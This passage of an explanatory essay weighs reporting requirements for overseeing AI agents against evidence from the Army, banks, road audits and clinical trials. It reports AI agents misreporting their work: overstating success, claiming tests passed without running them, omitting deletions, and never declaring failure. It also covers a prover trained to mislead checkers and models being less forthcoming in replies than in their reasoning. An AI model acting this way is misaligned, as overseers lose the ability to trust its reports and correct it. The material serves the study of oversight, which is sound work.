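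The reward that worked best for readability may explain the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues compared the checker's score for each solution with its average score for the same problem. If a solution scored 2 points above average, the solver earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. If the score was average or lower, the solver lost 1 point whether it was right or wrong, so a correct answer earned no more than a mistake when the checker found it unconvincing. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the checker didn't become steadily harder to fool.

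The size of the checker mattered too. The game worked similarly with checkers whose initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing as the prover's. With a checker as large as the prover, the solver's answers were accurate but hard to read. With a checker trained on a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, they were neither accurate nor readable. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

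This game also produces a model trained to mislead, the sneaky prover. In later rounds, its mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues say had flaws.

### A separate translator

If a model loses accuracy because it has to solve a problem and persuade a checker at the same time, separating the two tasks should help, as it did when models solved problems before formatting their answers. Kim and Lee trained one model only to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution for a checker. The translator earned a reward only if it kept the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which could see the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

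| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier game | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss in accuracy, but the design made this likely. A translator that copies the solver's answer will be exactly as accurate as the solver, and this one kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Since 43% of the answers were wrong, an overseer needs to know whether the rewritten solutions make mistakes easier to spot. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

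The 22.3% is also a poor guide to the usual size of the legibility tax. The model in Kim and Lee's version of the earlier game had no room to reason before writing its proof, and they acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the loss. If so, the tax might be much smaller for current reasoning models, which write working text before they answer. The experiment can't settle this, because its solver had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and its checker had 1.5 billion, both tiny by today's standards.

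A translator's proof also doesn't describe how the solver reached its answer. That's fine for a maths problem, where a valid proof is enough to show the answer is correct, but it makes the proof much less useful to an overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file.

### The monitorability tax

An overseer can instead read a model's working text to learn its reasons. Larger models do more computing for each piece of text they write, so they can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI tested whether this makes them harder to monitor. It trained a family of models with amounts of computing that varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

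The results are the basis for the monitorability tax, the extra computing needed to replace a large model at low effort with a smaller, easier-to-monitor one at higher effort. The smaller model may also do slightly worse on the tasks. An operator can choose whether to accept the monitorability tax, unlike the legibility tax, for each task, because it comes from the choice of model and effort and requires no special training.

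The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the others', perhaps by chance. OpenAI measured capability on the kinds of task the models were trained on, so the trade-off may differ on other tasks. It also left out waiting time, which could matter more to a customer than the cost of computing. The monitoring tests covered a limited set of behaviours, and models may act differently if they recognise a test.

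### Follow-up questions after an answer

OpenAI asked the model follow-up questions while it could still see its original reasoning and answer, which gave the monitor more reasoning to read. On average across OpenAI's tests and four of its reasoning models, these questions improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned with little effort. Asking repeatedly and showing the monitor all the new reasoning helped further.

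The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's replies to these questions. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in the reasoning before them. Someone who asks an agent "Did you take any shortcuts?" through an interface that hides its reasoning will therefore probably learn less than these results suggest. OpenAI calls the findings preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

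### Does reasoning get easier to read as models improve?

More capable models don't necessarily produce more useful reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar mismatch among 12 open models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning on maths, science and law-school logic problems, then gave two small models increasingly long portions of each and asked them to finish the problem. Reasoning ranked higher if it helped the small models reach the right answer. The table shows some of the results.

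| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to small models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4th |

Accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39), so the trade-off between them isn't strict. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate models and also ranked first for usefulness.

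Useful reasoning also helped a small monitor find mistakes in maths. Roytburg and colleagues scored the monitor from 0 to 1, based on how many wrong solutions it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. On problems that most of the models got wrong, it scored 0.80 when it read Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning and 0.47 when it read GPT-OSS-120B's. On science questions, they found no benefit after accounting for length, probably because the monitor didn't know enough science to check the facts. They tested only small models as readers, so people might find different reasoning useful.

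Training can improve a model's answers without making its reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. They planted hints in test questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. The table shows the average gain for the two models by type of training problem.

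| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In most set-ups, capability kept rising. The exception was training only on instructions, which brought the largest early gain in monitorability but made the smaller model considerably less capable. Adding instruction training after the other subjects worked better, raising the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

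Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing longer answers during maths training lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, while performance improved slightly. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, not the length limit during training. Xiong and colleagues' scores may also overstate how much the reasoning reveals, because the models that scored higher paid more attention to the question, which contained the hint, and their answers often drew less on the reasoning.

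Developers also train models to reason more briefly, because long reasoning is expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. In 11 of 15 set-ups, the shorter reasoning was less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar questions, mostly because the answers had become less consistent. A monitor could still usually tell when a user's opinion had swayed the model, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. It did worse with misleading medical cues, but only when the training had shortened the reasoning drastically. For one model, the monitor's score then fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

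Rewarding readability directly may have little effect on performance. In a test described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. But penalising what models write in their reasoning can make it less candid, according to earlier research that Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise.

The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* avoids penalties of this kind. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict, and it doesn't use a monitor's verdict. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, then tried to restore the monitorability that was lost. They measured monitorability by whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer, two qualities proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure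 Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025).

On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 when the model learned to be brief. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. The better reasoning took more text, but accuracy held steady or improved on the maths and on a broad knowledge test. However, a language model assigned the scores, and even the larger recovery was less than 0.2 points on the four-point scale.

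## How much the reports tell the overseer

A reporting requirement that makes work slower or worse may still be worth keeping if the overseer learns enough from the reports. Often the overseer learns little, because the worker leaves out what matters, reports something untrue, or sends more than the overseer can read.

### What coding agents leave out

When a coding agent finishes a task, the developer usually gets a short summary of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with both a summary and an automatic log, the summaries mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

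The study measures omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the summary refers to. Suppose an agent opens 14 files, edits two, runs the tests three times and deletes an old database table, for a total of 20 actions. It then writes, "I fixed the login bug, and the tests pass." One claim matches an edit and the other matches a test run, so the summary covers 2 of the 20 actions and the omission is 90%.

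A good summary should leave most of this out, because one that covered all 20 actions would just be a second log. The developer needs to know about the deleted table, but not about every file the agent opened. Yet mentioning the deletion would lower the omission figure from 90% to 85%, the same as mentioning one of the opened files. The figure therefore can't show whether a summary is dangerously incomplete.

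Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands, about one for every five sessions, that looked irreversible, such as those that delete whole folders. They don't report how often agents mentioned these commands, which would be more useful to an overseer.

The one-in-eleven figure also depends heavily on how long the summaries are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, and the typical session had 59 actions but only four claims in its summary. Even if all four claims were accurate, they could cover only 7% of the actions.

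The same problem affects their estimate of how much a reader could recover from the summary. A language model read only the summary and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running something. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log, so the researchers conclude that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. But they had told the model not to guess at actions the agent had probably taken. A list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. A developer who knows how agents work could fill in many routine steps, though the study had no human readers.

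Developers also can't treat a thin summary as a warning sign, because the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The study also compared summaries with the plans agents had stated beforehand. Agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). For example, an agent might plan to edit a file and run the tests, but then edit two files and stop. A summary describing an edit and a test run would match the plan better than the log.

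The measure creates part of this correlation. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no summary can match the plan better than the log. The measure can therefore detect drift only when the agent has departed from its plan. Even so, the summary was closer to the plan than the log was in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a summary. A developer who read one of those summaries could easily miss that the agent had not followed its plan.

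### Certificates for training that nobody did

An untrue report can do more harm than an incomplete one, because the overseer may act on it. In the US Army, the requirements made honest reporting almost impossible. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 count in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, but officers could rarely report that their unit hadn't finished.

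Officers certified training that hadn't taken place. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everybody got a certificate. Another captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if anyone tried to move them. In one brigade, the commander's weekly report was due on Friday, so the battalions needed theirs by Thursday and the companies needed theirs by Wednesday, which led the companies to describe events that hadn't happened yet.

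The people who received the reports knew that some were false, partly because some of them had written false reports themselves. "Nobody believes the data," said one member of the Army's headquarters staff. False reports also make honest ones less useful, because if every unit reports that it has completed all its training, headquarters can't tell which units did.

Wong and Gerras base their account on discussions with scores of officers, so it can't show how common false reports are. It does suggest that officers took care over reports their own commander would use and cut corners on ones they considered pointless. But they disagreed about which were pointless. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

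### Unfaithful reports by coding agents

Coding agents also report work as finished when it isn't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a report unfaithful if it contains a claim about the agent's own actions or results that is false or goes beyond the agent's evidence.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%) of a sample of 435 reports, and three or more in 57 of them. The reports came from the same collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, but Yang and colleagues don't present the 37% as an estimate for the whole collection, let alone for all coding agents. Most individual claims were faithful. The accuracy figures Yang and colleagues publish for their detection software imply that about a fifth of the claims they tested it on were unfaithful.

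To find out what goes wrong, the team analysed 339 other claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
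| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Presenting a possible cause of silent audio as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Reporting a new fix as live and healthy after a check on the old version |

These shares favour mistakes that users can spot. If an error was too subtle for anybody to challenge, it isn't in the table.

Agents seldom invented the work outright. In the "Done" case, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result, but to a different copy of the project from the one the user needed. Anthropic advises having an agent check each progress claim against a tool result. That check would catch an invented test run but might well miss this mistake, because the tests had passed and the upload had worked.

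Untrue reports also create more work. After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These times leave out the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

Software can find many unfaithful claims if it has the log as well as the report. When Yang and colleagues gave both to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A detector they built on the same model, with instructions on which kinds of mistake to look for, caught 87%, with 91% of its alarms correct. These scores measure agreement with the team's own labels, and the team hasn't tested whether the detector helps developers make better decisions.

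Overseers shouldn't assume that any AI checker will do this well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model accepted 67% of them, but a person who checked the same claims against the logs accepted only 36%. In one rejected case, the agent had reported that all tests passed without running any.

### An agent that never declared failure

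*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared how two agents reported failure on 361 desktop computer tasks. The stronger agent was built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, and the weaker one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller open model.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Times it claimed completion | 331 | 214 |
| Completion claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
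| Times it declared failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. In 61 of those 64 cases, it didn't mention any obstacle.

The stronger agent's completion claims gave an overseer almost no new information. It solved about 80% of tasks overall, and when it claimed to have solved one, it was right about 81% of the time. The weaker agent's claims were less reliable but more informative, because it solved 31% of tasks overall and 45% of those it claimed to have solved.

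Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the agent less willing to report trouble. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, because it covers two agents with different instructions. The stronger agent's instructions reserved the failure option for errors it couldn't recover from, and ruled out questioning an earlier stage's judgment that a task was possible. On four impossible tasks, the agent recognised the problem in its working text and then deferred to that judgment. The earlier stage had correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks, so the system as a whole did report some tasks that it couldn't do.

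The weaker agent's 142 declarations of failure are also less impressive because it apparently made them only when it had run out of steps, which takes no insight into what went wrong. It claimed completion in 214 of the 361 tasks and reached the limit of 100 steps in the other 147.

The records of the stronger agent's work were more informative than its reports. The agent wrote phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" in 83% of the runs it failed and 45% of those it completed. Its completion claims were right 88% of the time after ten steps or fewer, but only 41% after more than fifty. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm from signals like these. It caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in under 7% of successful runs. It missed all five failures in document editing and media playback because the agent tended to fail quickly on such tasks without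 showing signs of difficulty.

### Banks that report everything

Even accurate reports can be useless if there are too many of them. US banks must tell the government about transfers they suspect are money laundering. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious transfer, but not for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006; published in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011) models what banks will do under these rules.

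As a simplified example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its checks flag 80% of the laundering transfers and mistakenly flag 20% of the legal ones. Laundering then makes up 31% of the 260 flagged transfers (80 of 80 + 180) and 2.7% of the 740 unflagged ones (20 of 740).

Filing a report costs the bank $100. If it doesn't report a transfer that turns out to be laundering, there is a 20% chance that investigators will find out anyway and fine it. The bank will therefore file a report when:

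chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of the report

For a flagged transfer, this is true once the fine exceeds $1,625. For an unflagged one, it becomes true at $18,500.

| Fine | Transfers reported | Share of reported transfers that are laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,625 | 0 | No reports |
| $1,625 to $18,500 | 260 | 31% |
| Above $18,500 | 1,000 | 10% |

With the largest fines, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, including the 100 that are laundering. The government in this model sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was. It already knew that 10% of transfers were laundering, so it learns nothing from the reports, which cost the bank $100,000 to write.

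The example assumes a fixed chance of discovery, but in the full model the government decides how hard to investigate. If laundering becomes more harmful, the government investigates more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught. Counterintuitively, the fine should then go down, because otherwise the bank will start reporting everything.

Real reports are several pages long and describe the transfer, so investigators could pick out the serious cases if they had time to read every report. This makes the model's extreme result unlikely, but investigators can still miss important reports when there are too many weak ones.

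US figures up to 2004 fit the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for missing reports in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but prosecutions for money laundering declined after 1999. In 2005, the agency complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the transaction was suspicious. But these national trends, like the Chicago police figures, have no comparison group, and investigators' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks.

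Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure makes banks report the transfers they actually suspect. It suggests that the Italian banks hadn't yet reached the point where extra pressure produces only uninformative reports.

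### How people read an agent's steps

An AI agent can flood its overseer in the same way. At ten seconds per action, reading the log of a typical 59-action coding session would take about ten minutes. Someone overseeing 20 such sessions a day would spend more than three hours reading logs.

Few people seem to read that closely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise several recent studies of how people follow agents' work. In one, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb and didn't review everything. In another, Catalan and colleagues observed four software engineers, who paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details in the agent's output.

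In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people struggled to check an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A display designed to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy. That may be a drawback, because a confident overseer has less reason to check again.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, similarly argue that the running display in ChatGPT's agent mode shows too many steps for users to review and may discourage them from trying. Both are position papers, and Jang and Sundar present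 no new data.

The shortcuts people use to judge an agent's work can fail badly. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. But agents in the coding sessions dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps, and the agent that sent its work to the wrong place had passed all 225 tests.

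Spot checks may also miss the failures that matter most. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting its actions. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and didn't test whether people actually miss severe failures more often. But people who hadn't experienced a failure thought it harder to notice than those who had, so new users may at least know that they could miss something.

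### Paying for reports that tell headquarters less

A reporting requirement can degrade the work and still leave the overseer poorly informed. Wang and colleagues came close to this result when they required AI agents to provide stage tags. Missing tags ended many runs early, and the tags agents did provide were often wrong in the middle of a task.

Wong and Gerras describe a clearer case from Afghanistan and Iraq, where junior officers had to make a "storyboard", a set of PowerPoint slides, after every contact with the enemy. One captain had already given headquarters a spoken report and a written debrief by the time the slides were due. The captain had four hours between missions and had to choose between spending 15 minutes on the slides and spending them on planning the next operation.

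After a couple of months, the captain started reusing slides from similar incidents, and admitted that the slides no longer gave headquarters an accurate picture. A senior officer said that some people stopped reporting contact with the enemy to avoid making the slides. If so, the requirement deprived headquarters of information that a short radio message would have provided. Nobody measured whether operations suffered. Separately, one officer said that some reports seemed to waste a unit leader's time, but that when soldiers called for a casualty evacuation, they knew exactly why somebody needed the information and reported it quickly and accurately.

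## Setting the amount, timing and form of reporting

An overseer should require a report only when it is worth more than it costs. As a rule, that means requiring it when:

chance of a fault × added chance of catching it × loss avoided > reporting cost + cost of reading

Every term is an average for one task, and the two sides need the same unit, such as dollars or minutes of staff time.

The chance of a fault is the share of tasks in which something goes wrong that the overseer would want to fix. Guesses can be far off, so the safest way to estimate it is to have someone independent thoroughly check a random sample of finished tasks. When Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues planned the clinical trial audit described in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017), they expected to find major problems with 5–10% of patients, but their auditors found them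 with 62%.

Reviewers also have to agree on what a fault is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The added chance of catching a fault is the share of faults the overseer catches with the report, minus the share the overseer would catch anyway from logs, tests or complaints. An accurate report that only repeats the log therefore adds nothing. The easiest way to measure this is to plant faults and count how many the overseer finds.

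The loss avoided by catching a fault is the loss if nobody catches it minus the loss if somebody does, including the work of repairing it. It usually shrinks the longer the fault goes uncaught, and may be zero by the time a report arrives.

A reporting requirement can be worth keeping even if nobody reads the reports, as long as it improves the work enough to outweigh any extra time or computing it takes. New York's order to justify street stops seems to have done this.

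The burden of reading reports includes dealing with false alarms. If a report takes one minute to read, and one report in 20 raises a false alarm that takes 20 minutes to settle, each report takes two minutes on average. The burden of each report also depends on how many others the overseer has to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts software that refers five of an agent's actions a day to a human reviewer with software that refers 500. In its model, referring more actions makes the system safer up to a point, then less safe because the reviewer gets tired. This result comes from a simulated reviewer, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that reviews get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

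Drug regulators already use a looser version of this rule. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), the international standard for clinical trials, tells a trial's sponsor to consider how likely a harm is, how easily someone would detect it, and how much damage it would do, though it doesn't ask sponsors to multiply these together. It also tells them to match their procedures to the risks and avoid burdening staff and participants unnecessarily.

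### An invented example

Suppose a coding agent works on tasks that are worth $100 each if it succeeds. It introduces a fault in 2% of them, and catching a fault saves $500. Status reports during the work raise the share of faults caught by 40 percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The benefit is:

0.02 × 0.40 × $500 = $4 per task

But the reports also lower the agent's success rate by 5 points, which costs 0.05 × $100 = $5 per task. Reading each report costs another $1. Requiring reports on every task therefore loses a net $2 per task.

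The answer changes if the overseer can pick out the riskiest third of tasks, where the agent introduces faults 5% of the time. Reports on those tasks are worth requiring because the benefit is $10 per task and the cost is still $6. Since the average fault rate is 2%, the rate for the other two-thirds is 0.5%, and the benefit of reporting on them is only $1 per task.

Now suppose the agent writes the report after finishing the task, so writing it can't disturb the work. If writing costs almost nothing, the only cost left is the $1 for reading. The table shows the total gain or loss over 300 tasks, depending on how much of the $500 the overseer can still save by then.

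| Requirement | Reports on all 300 tasks | Reports on the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| During the work | −$600 | +$400 |
| Afterwards, catching a fault still saves $500 | +$900 | +$900 |
| Afterwards, catching a fault saves $250 | +$300 | +$400 |
| Afterwards, catching a fault saves nothing | −$300 | −$100 |

With these numbers, the overseer should ask for reports after a task if a late discovery saves more than half of what an early one would. If it saves less than half, reports during the riskiest tasks are better. When late reports save the full $500, reading them on the 200 safer tasks only breaks even, so the overseer can skip them.

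The rule is less helpful for rare disasters because it depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If a fault would cost $100,000 and the report raises the chance of catching it by 40 percentage points, the report is worth $40 when the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000 and $4 when it is 1 in 10,000. If the report costs $6 per task, the overseer would need to know which probability is closer to the truth, and would have to check thousands of tasks to find out.

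### Use the log first

An overseer should find out what the surrounding system already records before asking the worker for anything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' summaries leave out most of their logged actions. The overseer can read more of the log without interrupting the agent.

Overseers can also use a log to check what the agent reports. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which three separate programs record an agent's tool calls, commands and file changes, while the agent keeps its own account of the investigation. After the session, another program compares the account with the records and scores how faithful it was.

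The main drawback is that a log lists events in time order without showing which steps depended on which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this kind of record-keeping, contrasts logs with graphs that also show these dependencies. If an agent misread a price at step 3, the log would show the later purchase but not that the purchase relied on the misreading. Logs also leave out the worker's reasons.

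### Independent checks on Indonesian roads

When no system logs the work, an overseer can send someone to inspect it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages about to build a road with a government grant of around $8,800. Each village already had a reporting requirement. The local team received the money in three instalments and had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before receiving each of the last two.

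Olken measured the missing money without trusting these reports. After each road was finished, engineers dug samples from it to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The researchers also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid its workers. The missing money was the difference between what the village said it had spent and the road's estimated cost. Because some material always gets lost in construction, the team built four short test roads with measured quantities to find out how much loss was normal.

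Villages in randomly chosen areas learned before construction that government auditors would inspect the project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Olken separately tried to improve the village meetings by sending hundreds of invitations, in some villages with anonymous comment forms.

The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% in villages without it. The invitations raised participation in the meetings by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms detectably changed missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because villagers had a personal reason to check that they got paid. Few had the same reason to check the materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending.

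Olken concluded that the audits saved more than they cost, but almost 20% of the money remained unaccounted for. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but mostly ones like badly kept ledgers, which don't prove theft. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, apparently because the auditors didn't check who was hired.

Every village had to report, and the auditors used the financial records, so the experiment doesn't show that the villages could have stopped reporting. Villages whose paperwork the auditors rated higher also had less missing money. A self-report can therefore be useful as a claim for someone else to check, even if presenting it at a meeting achieves little.

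It's also unclear how well this would carry over to AI agents. The audits worked mainly by deterrence, and the effect was largest where the village head would soon face an election. AI agents don't face elections, so audits might catch their faults without preventing any, unless developers use the results in training.

### Report afterwards, unless that is too late

Auditors visited some of the Indonesian villages both during and after construction, and others only afterwards. Olken found no significant difference in missing spending between the two groups. A check may not need to happen during the work if people know it is coming.

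For language models, the better argument for waiting until the task is done to ask for a report is that the report can't disturb finished work. This is consistent with the gains from having models solve a problem first and format the answer second. An overseer can also limit follow-up questions to the few cases that look odd.

The overseer gives up the chance to step in. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people need to supervise agents while they run, because checking the output doesn't reliably catch agents' errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. That is a good reason to look at more than the final output, but a weaker reason to demand ongoing reports, since the overseer can watch the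 log or block certain actions instead.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The software can ask a person to approve each important action, let the agent act and then show the person the result, or let it run until something risky comes up. An operator can combine these by task and tool. For example, an agent might edit files freely and report afterwards, but need approval before it deletes a database. Keeping a backup would make the deletion reversible and might make the approval unnecessary.

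Some questions also have to come early because later work depends on the answers. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent looks for ambiguities in a plan before carrying it out. If the plan leaves an important choice open, the agent asks before starting the work that depends on it. Asking takes little time compared with the work that a wrong guess could waste.

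*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) turns the timing of reviews into a mathematical problem. An agent works through a series of stages, and a person can review only some of them. Each review takes effort, but the person's feedback can correct the draft so far and guide the remaining stages. The best schedule is the one with the lowest total of:

shortfall in the final result + cost of all the reviews

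An early review can improve more of the remaining work, but it gives the reviewer less to judge. This tradeoff gives no reason to space reviews equally, so a rule like "report every ten steps" is convenient but unlikely to be the best option.

### Check a sample

The best experiments on lighter oversight come from medical research. A trial's sponsor traditionally sends monitors to each hospital to compare the trial's data with patients' medical records. Hospitals have to record the data however often the monitors visit, so these experiments test how much checking is worthwhile but provide little evidence about the burden of writing reports.

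Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to extensive or lighter monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data. Under lighter monitoring, they checked that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only a sample. In medium-risk trials, the sample covered at least 20% of a site's patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems. In low-risk trials, monitors normally visited each site once. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as lighter monitoring.

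Auditors who didn't know how a site had been monitored then looked for major problems in 1,618 patients' files. They found at least one for 64.2% of patients at sites with extensive monitoring and 59.2% at sites with lighter monitoring. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, the two rates were almost the same. Given the margin of error, extensive monitoring could have prevented or fixed problems for at most 8.2 more patients in every 100 than lighter monitoring did.

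This is strong evidence that the extra checking achieved little, but the lighter checking may not have achieved much either. Later patients at a site didn't consistently have fewer problems than earlier ones, so there was no sign that either kind of monitoring prevented them. Brosteanu and colleagues blame many of the problems on overly complicated trial rules, which no amount of checking would fix. Their study left out high-risk trials.

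Lighter monitoring did seem to miss some serious adverse events, such as dangerous reactions to a treatment. Auditors found 290 that sites had reported late or not at all. With lighter monitoring, sites had never reported 31% of them (50 of 162), compared with 18% (23 of 128) with extensive monitoring. More visits apparently led sites to report some events late instead of never. A sponsor could check every patient for serious adverse events and only a sample of patients for everything else.

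A sample was good enough for estimating how common problems were. Monitors found problems with 64.1% of the patients they checked under the lighter scheme and 62.0% under the extensive one. But small samples are poor at finding rare faults. The chance of seeing at least one fault in a random sample is:

1 − (1 − fault rate)^(number of tasks checked)

Checking 20 tasks will reveal at least one faulty task 88% of the time if 10% of tasks are faulty, but only 18% of the time if 1% are.

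*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a large HIV trial needed annual visits from monitors. All 196 sites had their data checked centrally and did their own checks twice a year. About half of them, chosen at random, also got the annual visits. The study recorded violations of the trial's rules, or late reports of medical events, for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others.

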